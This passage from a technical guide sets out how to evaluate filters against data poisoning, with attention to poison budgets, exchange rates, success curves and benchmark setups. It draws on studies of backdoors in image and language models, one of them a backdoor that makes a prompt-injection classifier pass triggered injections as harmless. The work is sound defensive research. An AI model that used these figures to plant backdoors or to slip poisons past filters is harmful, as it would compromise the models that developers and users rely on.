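Neither study tested why the two attacks behave differently, but the trigger is a plausible explanation. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it would do little to remove the model's response to the trigger. The basic version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger and changes how the model answers ordinary questions. Clean examples train the model to answer such questions without the bias, so adding more of them could weaken the attack.

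The strength of each poison may also matter. A sudden switch to gibberish or German is unmistakable, and a model might learn it from a few hundred examples. A Phantom Transfer poison looks like an ordinary short answer and presumably carries a much weaker signal. The model may learn that signal only as an average over the whole dataset.

The studies also tested very different shares of poison. Poisons never made up more than about 0.014% of the tokens in the pretraining runs, compared with 40% of the examples in the Phantom Transfer comparison. The fine-tuning tests narrow this gap a little, since one Llama model was trained on 100 poisons among 1,000 examples. The count could matter more when poisons are rare, and the share when they are common.

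The older image results only partly fit the trigger explanation. Neither Convex Polytope nor Feature Collision has a trigger, but at a fixed share of the data, Convex Polytope became weaker as the dataset grew, while Feature Collision became stronger. A better test would be to repeat the Phantom Transfer comparison with the backdoor version of the attack. If the trigger explains the difference, the backdoor's success should depend on the number of poisons rather than their share.

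An evaluator can check which measure matters for a particular attack by training on three datasets:

- 500 poisons in 100,000 photographs
- 500 poisons in 50,000 photographs
- 250 poisons in 50,000 photographs

The attack should have similar success rates on the two datasets with 500 poisons if the count matters, and on the two that are 0.5% poisoned if the share matters.

### Effects of a filter on count and share

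When a filter removes clean examples by mistake, the poisons' share of the data rises but their number stays the same. This helps an attack that depends on the share but makes no difference to one that depends on the count.

For a good filter, the count and the share differ when the filter is strict enough to remove much of the clean data. With 90% recall, 50 of 500 poisons remain, however much clean data the filter removes. At a 2% false-positive rate, the poisons' share of the data also falls to about a tenth of its original value. At a 50% false-positive rate, it falls only to about a fifth, because the filter has also removed half the clean data.

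Even a filter that can't recognise poison may stop an attack that depends on the count. Discarding 90% of the data at random would leave about 50 poisons, but their share would stay at 0.5%. Filters for web text can come close to random removal. Those that Graf and colleagues studied removed nearly all pages with comments, poisoned or not. Of 250 poisoned pages, about 14 would get through, but their share among pages with comments would fall by only about a quarter.

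If the defender doubled the dataset by adding trustworthy clean data, the poisons' share would halve but their count would stay the same. The pretraining results suggest that this would hardly weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger.

All this assumes that the developer trains on whatever remains. A developer who needs a fixed amount of data may replace the discarded examples with new ones from the same source, which can bring in more poison. The developer could also make more passes over the smaller dataset. If a filter removes half the data and the developer doubles the number of passes, the model trains on each surviving poison twice as often.

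### Budgets based on the attacker's access

An evaluator should test amounts of poison that an attacker could plausibly submit. An attacker who posts material on the web can add only as much as the developer collects. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. Depending on the class, the largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs).

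An attacker who controlled the largest source for one class might therefore poison 5–14% of that class, or 0.5–1.4% of a dataset with ten equal classes. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, 10% of one class is only about 0.01% of the data. The 500 poisons in the running example would be 5% of a class of 10,000, at the low end of the 5–14% range. But a website that supplies 5 of the first 100 search results may not supply 500 of the first 10,000, so an attacker with one website might not be able to place 500 poisons.

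An attacker may be able to insert more poison into web text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. The same share of 260 billion tokens would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

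The number of examples a data supplier can poison grows with the size of the order, so a share of the data is the natural measure. A contractor who writes a tenth of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set could poison up to 1,000 examples. According to the pretraining study, attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but researchers know less about how practical this would be. The Phantom Transfer datasets are fully poisoned, which implies a supplier who controls the whole dataset.

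The model's builder can also be the attacker. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a builder who fine-tunes a model to give biased answers on chosen topics and then distributes it through a platform such as Hugging Face. They note that earlier work mostly used poison rates of 5% or less, because an outside attacker has to avoid notice, but a builder can poison much or all of the data. Filtering before training doesn't protect users from such a builder, who decides whether to filter. Evaluators of filters therefore have little reason to test such high rates unless a data supplier could reach them too.

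### Budgets measured in time

A limit on the number of poisons means little if the attacker can cheaply add more, for example by posting again or opening more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limits on time instead. They use the date on which each example became available for collection and define

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1 \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

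where *t*_end is the end of data collection, and *t*_first and *t*_last are the dates of the earliest and latest poisons. If collection ends in December and the attacker posts from March to May, the earliness is 10 months and the duration is 3 months, however many poisons the attacker posts.

These measures assume that attackers can choose when to post but can't set the dates themselves. This assumption is reasonable for a site that records upload dates itself, but not for a page whose owner writes the date. For such a page, the defender can use the date its own crawler first fetched it.

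Wang and Feizi tested the idea on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories after training only on earlier months. Their defence trains a separate classifier on each month's headlines and has the latest 24 vote. An attacker who is active for three months can corrupt at most three votes. If 18 classifiers choose the correct category and 6 choose another, the attacker has to switch six votes to force a tie, so an attack of five months or less can't change the answer, even with unlimited poisons.

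For a sizeable share of the test headlines, the vote was secure against any attack that began no more than 8–11 months before the end of collection, or lasted no more than 6–9 months. The limit on duration is lower because such an attack can fall anywhere in the 24 months, while one that starts late can affect only the most recent votes. These figures are mathematical guarantees calculated from the votes, not results from actual attacks. Even without any poison, the best undefended model classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

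The protection depends on keeping the months separate. If each classifier trains on 12 months of headlines, one month of poisoning can affect 12 of the 24 votes. Most models train on all their data together, so limiting how long an attacker can add poisons does not guarantee a limit on the damage.

Wang and Feizi point out that evaluators can combine the two kinds of limit. In the running example, the budget could be 500 photographs, all uploaded in the last three months of collection.

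### Reporting the amount of poison

A paper should report the number of poisons, the size of the dataset, the poisons' share of it and the number of passes through the data, before and after filtering. The table gives these figures for the running example, assuming the model makes 20 passes.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 500 | 50 |
| All photographs | 100,000 | 97,560 |
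| Poisons' share | 0.5% | 0.051% |
| Passes through the data | 20 | 20 |
| Total views of poisons | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The number of passes over the training data varies widely between studies. The Llama models trained on each poison once, and the Phantom Transfer models usually trained on each one twice. In the older image tests, the clean-label backdoor model made 100 passes over 500 poisons, for a total of 50,000 exposures, not counting any random changes to the images. Training on one poison 100 times may not have the same effect as training on 100 different poisons once, so the total number of exposures can't replace the number of different poisons.

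For text, the share also depends on whether it is a share of documents or of tokens. The poisoned documents in the pretraining study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were shorter on average, the poisons would make up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

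## Varying the budget to find how many poisons an attack needs

At the stricter setting in the running example, the filter removes 490 of the attacker's 500 poisons. Suppose the 10 survivors have no measurable effect on the model, so the evaluator reports that the filter stops the attack. If the attacker submits 2,500 poisons and recall stays at 98%, 50 will survive, the same number as at the original setting, where the attack succeeded 30% of the time.

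A test at one budget shows only whether the filter stops an attacker who submits that many poisons. An attacker who can submit more probably will, especially after reading that 500 weren't enough. The evaluator therefore has to vary the budget to find how many poisons the attack needs to work.

### Required budget and exchange rate

The required budget is the smallest submitted budget that reaches a stated attack success rate. For a target rate *a*, it is

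$$B_F(a) = \min\{m : \text{ASR}_F(m) \ge a\} \qquad B_0(a) = \min\{m : \text{ASR}_0(m) \ge a\}$$

where the subscript *F* means that the defender filters the data and 0 means that there is no filter. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two:

$$E(a) = \frac{B_F(a)}{B_0(a)}$$

An exchange rate of 10 means that the attacker has to submit ten times as many poisons to get the same result.

Suppose the defender in the running example considers a 25% attack success rate unacceptable, and that 40 poisons in the training data are enough to reach it. If recall doesn't depend on the budget, the attack needs the following budgets.

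| Setting | Recall | Required budget | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 40 | 1 |
| Original | 90% | 400 | 10 |
| Stricter | 98% | 2,000 | 50 |

These figures come from the formula for survivors. If *s\** survivors are enough, the attacker needs *m*(1 − *r*) = *s\**, so

$$B_F = \frac{s^*}{1-r} \qquad E = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The exchange rate rises steeply as recall approaches 100%. Raising recall from 90% to 91% increases the rate from 10 to about 11, but raising recall from 98% to 99% doubles the rate from 50 to 100.

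The formula also uses the average number of poisons that survive filtering. If the filter had an independent 90% chance of catching each poison, fewer than 40 of 400 would survive nearly half the time. To be 95% sure that at least 40 survive, an attacker would have to submit about 510.

If the attack depends on the poisons' share of the data rather than their number, the clean examples that the filter wrongly removes help the attacker. For rare poisons, the exchange rate is then about (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), where *q* is the false-positive rate. The rate is 9.8 at the original setting and 45 at the stricter one. A filter whose recall equals its false-positive rate has an exchange rate of 1, because it leaves the share unchanged.

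These budgets would stop only an attacker who cannot supply enough photographs. Judging by the image-search counts in the previous section, the largest source for a class of 10,000 photographs might supply 500 to 1,400 of them. An attacker who controlled that source could submit 400 poisons but not 2,000. The stricter setting might therefore stop this attacker where the original would not, but it would also discard many more clean photographs.

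### Filtering as a constant-factor cost

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) make a similar calculation in an appendix to *TARE*, a paper about how much backdoor defences reduce accuracy. They start from the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the pretraining study. To get that many past a filter, an attacker would have to submit 2,500 documents if it removes 90% of poisons, and 25,000 if it removes 99%. They argue that neither number is a barrier on the web, since an extra document costs an attacker almost nothing. Filtering would then multiply the number of documents an attacker has to submit by a constant, without limiting what the attack can achieve. They conclude that "the meaningful figure for a filter is the exchange rate it imposes", and say that none of the defence papers they surveyed reports it.

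The recommendation is good, but the argument for it relies on the filter being "approximately independent", meaning roughly that the chance of catching one poison doesn't depend on how many others there are. The appendix contains no experiment with a filter, so it doesn't test this assumption.

The starting figure of 250 is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues ran their own test on a language model with 410 million parameters and measured success rates of 56–79% with 50 poisoned documents and 100% with 250. Success stayed about the same up to 5,000. They tested nothing between 50 and 250, so an attacker who wanted 90% success might need far fewer than 250 documents. If so, the budgets needed with filtering would fall in proportion.

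Independence seems reasonable for the web-text filters studied by Graf and colleagues, because the content of a comment hardly affected whether its page survived. About 4% of posted comments got through, an exchange rate of about 25 posted comments for each survivor. If 250 surviving comments were enough, the attacker would have to post about 6,300. This figure is rough because comments aren't the same as the documents in the pretraining study, but a determined attacker could probably post that many.

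Other attackers may face higher costs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) assume in *Mithridates* that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised, because each additional batch requires creating accounts and avoiding moderators. Under that assumption, an exchange rate of 100 makes the attack about 100 times as expensive. That rate can be trivial for an attacker running a script on unmoderated comment sections, but prohibitive for one who needs a verified account for every ten photographs.

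### When recall changes with the budget

If recall depends on the number of poisons, the number of survivors is

$$s(m) = m\,(1 - r(m))$$

and the required budget is the smallest *m* for which *s*(*m*) reaches *s\**. Treating *m* as continuous, the number of survivors grows at the rate

$$s'(m) = 1 - r(m) - m\,r'(m)$$

Extra poisons therefore increase the number of survivors only while *m r′*(*m*) is less than 1 − *r*(*m*).

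Suppose a filter looks for groups of similar examples, and it catches 90% of 200 poisons, 95% of 400 and 97.5% of 800. 20 survive in each case. If this pattern continues, an attacker who needs 40 survivors can't get them by submitting more of the same poisons, so the required budget is infinite. An evaluator who tested only 200 poisons and applied the formula 1/(1 − *r*) would predict a required budget of 400.

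Recall can also fall as the budget grows, for example when a filter always removes the same number of examples.

An older comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that, as the budget changes, recall can rise for one filter and fall for another. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, tested SPECTRE and PBE, which compares the predictions of a backdoored model with those of a partly repaired one. The table shows how many poisons each filter missed, calculated from the published counts of poisons removed.

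| Attack | SPECTRE, 500 poisons | PBE, 500 poisons | SPECTRE, 5,000 poisons | PBE, 5,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12 | 45 | 741 | 59 |
| Blend | 8 | 17 | 176 | 40 |
| SIG | 11 | 27 | 151 | 44 |

With 500 poisons, SPECTRE missed fewer than PBE in all three attacks, so an evaluator who tested only that budget would have recommended SPECTRE. But with 5,000 poisons, SPECTRE missed more than PBE in all three. For BadNets, the larger budget increased the number of poisons SPECTRE missed by a factor of 62, compared with 1.3 for PBE.

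Niu and colleagues attribute the change to the number of poisons, but the size of the dataset may have changed too. The 500 poisons seem to come from a random tenth of the training data and the 5,000 from the full training set, so poisons could have made up 10% of the data both times. Their counts also leave out the clean images the filters removed, so readers can't tell whether either filter was stricter in one of the tests. The comparison still gives a reason to test filters at more than one budget.

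### Success curves

A success curve plots the attack success rate against the submitted budget. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* plots one in unusually small steps. The study trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the classifier label injections containing the trigger as harmless. The study used 546 clean training examples and no filter. The table shows part of the curve, with three runs at each poison count except 10, which had one.

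| Poisons | Mean attack success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | – |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The study's thresholds of 15, 19 and 23 poisons come from these results. The lowest is the threshold for a statistically detectable effect. It may be too high, because the study tested no budgets between 10 and 15 poisons and the success rate was already 31% at 15.

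The dip at 22 is probably noise. With three runs and a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, the standard error of the mean is about 12.5 points, which is larger than the drop from 21 to 22.

The thresholds also apply only to this model and attack. A larger model from the same family reached 58% success with 5 poisons and was close to its maximum by 15. With a smaller adapter, 25 poisons produced 52.8% success, compared with 100% for the standard size. With a different trigger, 25 poisons produced 79.4%. An evaluator therefore can't divide the filtered budget from one training setup by the required budget from another.

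Comparing the whole curves with and without a filter can show whether the filter behaves as the simple formula assumes. If recall is constant and the surviving poisons are typical, a filter with 90% recall should shift the whole curve to ten times the budget. The two curves would then have the same shape on a logarithmic budget axis, and the exchange rate would be 10 at every target. If the gap between them varies, recall may be changing with the budget, or the survivors may be stronger or weaker than the average poison.

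### Which poisons the evaluator chooses

The adapter study attributes the wide variation in results between 18 and 22 poisons to the choice of examples, since some random selections produced a working backdoor and others didn't. At 22 poisons, the average success rate was 69%, but the published mean and standard deviation imply that at least one of the three runs exceeded 80%. If the choice of examples explains the variation, averaging over random selections understates what a careful attacker could do with the same number of poisons.

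The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because one random seed controlled the choice of poisons, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Any of these could have produced the variation. An evaluator could separate them by training several adapters on the same poisons with different starting weights and data orders, then repeating this with other selections of poisons. The 2023 comparison by Li, Xia and colleagues offers more direct evidence, because choosing influential poisons made the attack more successful at the same poison rate.

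A required budget measured with random poisons is therefore an upper estimate of what the best attacker needs. The effect on the exchange rate is harder to predict. More influential poisons lower the budget required without a filter, but if the filter catches them more often, the budget required with it may fall by less or even rise. Evaluators should use the same selection method for both budgets and report it.

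### Too many poisons

A larger budget can also harm the attack. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a trade-off in which adding more poisons makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

The study covers defences that inspect or repair a finished model, not filters. For each number of poisons, it measures effectiveness, robustness and detectability. Effectiveness is the attack success rate, and robustness is the attack success rate after a defence. Detectability is the area under a detector's ROC curve on a balanced set of clean and backdoored models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

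Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that studies underestimate defences by testing detection and repair separately, because a real attacker has to get past both. They report that their defences countered all the poisoning attacks they tested while reducing accuracy by at most 2%. The defences needed trusted clean images amounting to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet.

Filters can create a similar trade-off. TraceGuard, for example, missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at low poisoning rates but caught them at 20%. An attack's success rate with the defense in place may therefore rise and then fall as the budget grows, so an evaluator should keep testing past the first budget that works. If the success rate does fall, the evaluator should report both the smallest and the largest successful budgets.

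This trade-off also weakens the argument that an attacker can simply submit more poisons. Suppose the defender in the running example discards the whole dataset if it appears to contain 1,000 or more poisons. At the original setting, an attacker could succeed with any budget from 400 to 999. At the stricter setting, the attack needs 2,000 poisons, so no budget would work, even if the attacker could easily supply that many.

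### Related measures

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) measures the resistance point, which is similar to a required budget. The paper plots attack success against the poisoned share of the data, and the resistance point is the share at which the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. In practice, the paper uses the share at which success is midway between its lowest and highest values.

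The definition is somewhat ambiguous because the inflection point can change if the evaluator plots the logarithm of the share rather than the share. The printed formula for the midpoint also gives half the difference between the highest and lowest success rates rather than their average. If success ranges from 10% to 100%, the formula gives 45%, but the midpoint is 55%. The choice matters little on a steep curve, but stating a target success rate, such as 50%, avoids the problem and makes attacks with different maximum success rates easier to compare.

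To audit a model without knowing which attack it will face, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a deliberately easy backdoor whose trigger covers 5% of each input. They reason that realistic attacks have smaller triggers and need more poisons. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point for this backdoor was 0.006% of the training data, or three images.

They then searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that raised the resistance point. For the easy backdoor on CIFAR-10, it rose by a factor of 5.3 to 0.032%, while accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. This result gives an exchange rate between resistance and accuracy for a change in training instead of a filter, three years before *TARE* called for such a rate. For four more realistic attacks, the same kind of change raised the resistance point by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.7. Larger increases reduced accuracy much more,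 from 89.3% to 46.9% for settings that raised the easy backdoor's resistance point by a factor of 104.

Other work measures the strength of the trigger instead of the number of poisons. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, define a budget curve as the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a target success rate when the attacker poisons a share *p* of one class. They study a simplified model with a single artificial neuron and find, for small *p*,

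$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \propto p^{-1/4}$$

The exponent is −1/2 if the model's internal features stay fixed during training and −1/4 if the model learns features from the data. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the poisons and hardly any clean data. According to these formulas, the attacker could compensate with a trigger about 3.2 times as strong if the features are fixed, or 1.8 times as strong if the model learns them. This assumes the filter still removes 90% of the poisons, although a stronger trigger may be easier to detect. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it covers only the poisoned share of the data and can't predict how many poisons an attack needs.

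In the same model, attack success has a ceiling below 100%. For rare poisons, Seddik and Seddik give it as Φ(*S* + 1/*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *S* measures how well separated the two classes are. If clean accuracy is 94%, the ceiling is about 98.6%, so strengthening the trigger would never raise attack success to 99%.

If a sweep finds an attack that works with 40 poisons, the best possible attack needs at most 40. A certified bound gives a minimum instead, by proving that no attack below a certain size can change a model's answer. Wang and Feizi's voting defence gives guarantees of this kind for the timing of an attack. To get one for the number of poisons, a defender could divide the data at random, using a rule that sends each example to one classifier regardless of what else is in the data. Each added poison can then affect only one vote, so an 18–6 vote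 can withstand five.

Such a guarantee applies to one test input at a time. If 80% of the test inputs have certificates against five poisons, no attack with five poisons can succeed on more than 20% of the inputs. For a backdoor, the certificate must also cover the trigger that the attacker adds to the test input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted in 2023 that the certified backdoor defences they cited covered triggers of only one to four pixels, with accuracy losses comparable to those of their most resistant settings. The true required budget lies somewhere between the certified minimum and the smallest successful attack.

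### The case for a fixed budget

Most evaluations use one budget or a few, partly because each additional budget requires training more models. One sweep in *Mithridates* used 27 models. On one graphics processor, a sweep that size takes about four hours for CIFAR-10, at 8–10 minutes per model, and more than three days for ImageNet, at 170 minutes per model. Measuring an exchange rate requires one sweep with the filter and one without, and repeated runs multiply the time further. A full sweep may be too expensive for a large language model.

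A fixed budget also makes papers easier to compare, and sometimes it matches a real limit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that data collectors can set quotas to stop one source from supplying too much of a dataset. If a quota allows each contributor 500 photographs and the attacker can't open a second account, a test with 500 poisons shows the defender whether the attack works within that quota.

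But the comparison between papers is less reliable than it looks. In the running example, 300 poisons leave 30 survivors at the original setting and 6 at the stricter one. Both are below the 40 needed to reach the 25% target, so the attack fails at both settings. With 5,000 poisons, 500 and 100 survive, and the attack succeeds at both. Only a budget of at least 400 and less than 2,000 would show that the stricter setting stops an attack that succeeds at the original one.

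Even when there is a real cap, a single test doesn't show the margin of safety. Filters with required budgets of 550 and 5,000 could both pass at 500, but the first would fail if the attacker obtained one more account. An evaluator who can't run a full sweep can test the usual budget and one five or ten times as large. If the larger attack also fails, the required budget is probably higher still, although a budget between the two could succeed if the attack's success rises and then falls as the budget grows.

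### Running a sweep

Before varying the budget, the evaluator should fix the target success rate, the training method, and the rules for selecting poisons and setting the filter's threshold. If the threshold is calculated from the data, it may change with the budget, but the evaluator shouldn't adjust it by hand for each budget. The evaluator also has to decide whether poisons replace clean examples or are added to them. The adapter study added poisons, which kept the amount of clean data constant across budgets.

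The budgets should increase by a constant factor at first, because the required budget could be in the tens or the thousands. Doubling from 25 to 3,200 takes only eight budgets. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov spaced theirs exponentially from 0.001% to 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, 0.001% is half an image, so the first few budgets in such a sweep can't all be different numbers of poisons. Evaluators should choose whole numbers of poisons and calculate the percentages from them.

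A coarse sweep gives only a range for the exchange rate. Suppose that without a filter the attack fails with 25 poisons and works with 50, and that with a filter it fails with 200 and works with 400. If success rises steadily with the budget, the exchange rate could be anywhere from 4 (200 / 50) to 16 (400 / 25). A finer sweep between those budgets narrows the range.

Interpolation can give an estimate between two budgets, but it is no substitute for the finer sweep. If success is *a*₁ at *m*₁ and *a*₂ at *m*₂, interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives

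$$\log m^* = \log m_1 + \frac{a - a_1}{a_2 - a_1}\,(\log m_2 - \log m_1)$$

In the adapter study's initial sweep, the success rate was 1.7% with 10 poisons and 100% with 25. For a 50% target, the formula gives about 16 poisons. In the finer sweep, the success rate was only 30.6% with 16 poisons and first passed 50% with 19.

Counting the poisons that survive filtering can save some training. The evaluator can run the filter at every budget, see roughly where enough poisons survive, and train final models only around that point. The evaluator still has to train those final models on the actual survivors. This saves less training if the filter first needs a model trained on the poisoned data.

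Each repetition should select new poisons, rerun the filter and train a new model. Training several models on one filtered dataset misses the variation in what the filter catches. Most repetitions should go to budgets near the target, where results vary most. At 22 poisons in the adapter study, the standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points. With that much variation, reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 19 runs.

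Noise can also make a curve cross the target more than once. With a 75% target, the adapter results are above the target at 21 poisons, below it at 22 and above it again at 23. The strict definition gives a required budget of 21, but this depends on a difference between 21 and 22 that is probably due to chance. If the evaluator assumes that more poisons can't weaken the attack, the results for 21 and 22 are averaged to 73.9%, and the required budget becomes 23. That assumption is reasonable without a filter, but with a filter, adding poisons may really weaken the attack. The safest way to decide is to do more runs at these budgets.

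Some attacks won't reach the target at any budget tested. If an attack still misses the target under the stricter setting with 1,600 poisons, the evaluator should report a required budget above 1,600 and an exchange rate above 40. Recording the required budget as exactly 1,600 would understate the protection, and leaving the attack out would bias an average over many attacks. Taking the median over attacks avoids both problems as long as more than half of them reached the target. If the smallest budget tested already works, the evaluator should report the required budget as at most that number.

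If the attack misses the target even without a filter, the evaluator can't report an exchange rate. The target may be too high for that attack, or the largest budget may be too small. The evaluator can choose a lower target, but should then recalculate every filter's exchange rate at that target.

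## Comparing attacks under one protocol

A required budget or exchange rate describes one attack in one experimental setup. When two attacks come from different papers, their results may differ because of the setups. To rank the attacks, an evaluator needs a protocol, a fixed set of rules for running and scoring every attack.

### Conditions that have to match

Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four attacks in setups close to those of the original papers, then changed one part at a time. At first, Feature Collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 trials. Both original papers had used models trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm. When the researchers switched to the algorithm that most developers of image models used and added random flips and crops of the training images, the success rates fell to 51%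 for Feature Collision and 19% for Convex Polytope, a gap of 32 points.

The choice of model mattered too. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when ResNet-18, a more common network, replaced the original. To rank attacks, researchers therefore have to test them with the same dataset, model and training recipe.

Attacks can be compared fairly only if the attackers have the same knowledge of the defender. In one test, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the defender's model and 8.5% when the defender used a different one.

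The targets should also match across attacks. The Feature Collision paper mostly tried to get planes classified as frogs, while the Convex Polytope paper tried to get frogs classified as ships. Success rates changed dramatically when Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the classes at random. An evaluator can draw one random set of targets and use it for every attack.

The evaluator should test each attack with the same series of budgets and the same limit on changes to each poison. If the test includes a filter, the evaluator should also match the false-positive rate across attacks. Using the same threshold may not be enough, because some filters calculate their scores from a model trained on the poisoned data. The same threshold could remove 2% of the clean examples in one test and 6% in another.

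Finally, the attacks need the same definition of success. Backdoors and single-target attacks don't belong in the same ranking, because success rates are usually measured over test inputs for backdoors and over attempts for single-target attacks.

### What published evaluations test

*SoK* shows that published tests rarely match in these ways. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. The newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

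The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%, though the rates were often arbitrary. The review doesn't report how many papers omit attack success measured without the defence.

These findings apply only partly to filters. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and 33% work during training. The review includes some filters, such as spectral signatures, in the second group.

The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four model designs and three datasets, using more than 170 days of computing time. A table in the paper lists 16 defences, though the count is 15 in other passages. The table below gives average attack success against four of the defences on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

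| Defence | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

Spectral signatures was only 7 points worse than PDB at 0.5% poison, but 75 points worse at 20%. A paper that tested only the lowest rate would have made the two look similar.

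The results also suggest that low poisoning rates don't favour every defence. As the poisoning rate rose, attack success increased under spectral signatures and BadExpert but fell under NAD and PDB. The undefended attacks probably grew stronger too, since attack success under BadExpert rose by 32 points even though BadExpert hardly reduced it at any poisoning rate.

However, the columns don't cover the same attacks. One of the five, Narcissus, poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Each class is 1% of CIFAR-100, so Narcissus can't reach 5% or 20%. It was hard for many defences to stop, so its absence at those budgets may explain part of the drop for NAD and PDB. An evaluator who averages over attacks should use the same attacks at every budget.

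### The same attack and defence in two setups

Two papers can report very different results for nominally the same attack and defence. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues compared their setup with BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Both used BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a small patch, and fine-tuned the model on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. The learning rate, number of passes and amount of clean data were the same. Afterwards, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time in BackdoorBench and 36.9% of the time in the team's setup.

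The two setups had trained the poisoned model differently in the first place. The team therefore tried other training recipes in its own setup.

| Setup | Passes | Learning rate | Runs | Attack success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | 100 | 0.01 | 11 | 1.5% |
| Team's setup | 40 | 0.1 | 8 | 36.9% |
| Team's setup | 40 | 0.01 | 3 | 13.2% |
| Team's setup | 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 2.0% |

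Copying BackdoorBench's learning rate closed only part of the gap, but copying its number of training passes as well closed almost all of it. The team doesn't attribute the gap to a single cause, because the models trained for 100 passes also had slightly weaker backdoors before the defence (90% success, compared with 94–95% for 40 passes at the same learning rate).

The setups may also have differed in model design and poisoning rate. According to one passage, both used the same model design, but another describes a variant of ResNet-18 with 10% poison for BackdoorBench and the standard ResNet-18 with 5% for the team. These differences probably mattered less than the training, since changing only the training nearly closed the gap.

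Fine-tuning a finished model isn't filtering, but the same problem could affect filters that look for poisons inside a trained model, because the training recipe may change how easy the poisons are to detect.

### A training schedule that distorted the cost of defences

Training schedules can also distort how much a defence seems to reduce accuracy. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which tends to improve accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its models for 100 passes and normally lowers the rate gradually. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the settings instead lower it in steps that start after pass 100, when training has already finished, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code used these steps in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the steps.

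The resulting models start with lower accuracy. Fine-tuning then improves it, so the defence appears to both remove the backdoor and raise accuracy. BackdoorBench's overall rating counts such a gain as zero accuracy loss, which hides the unusual increase.

To find out how much of the change has nothing to do with the backdoor, Xu and colleagues put a never-poisoned model through the same defence. This control model has the same training recipe and random seed as the poisoned one. If *Q* is clean accuracy, *D* is the defence, *f*_p is the poisoned model and *f*₀ is the control, then

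$$\text{reported cost} = Q(f_p) - Q(D(f_p)) \qquad \text{control cost} = Q(f_0) - Q(D(f_0))$$

They call the control cost the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the control's training data contained up to ten poisoned images. They used a control only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time.

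They then swapped the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over eleven runs and three defences.

| Attack settings | Learning rate falls during training | Control accuracy before the defence | Control cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | No | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | Yes | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, original | Yes | 93.71% | +0.50 |
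| BadNets, swapped | No | 91.09% | −2.08 |

A negative accuracy drop means accuracy rose. The training schedule predicted the sign in 131 of 132 combinations of run and defence, whichever attack's settings the control used. These models had no working backdoor to remove, so the apparent benefit came from finishing the training.

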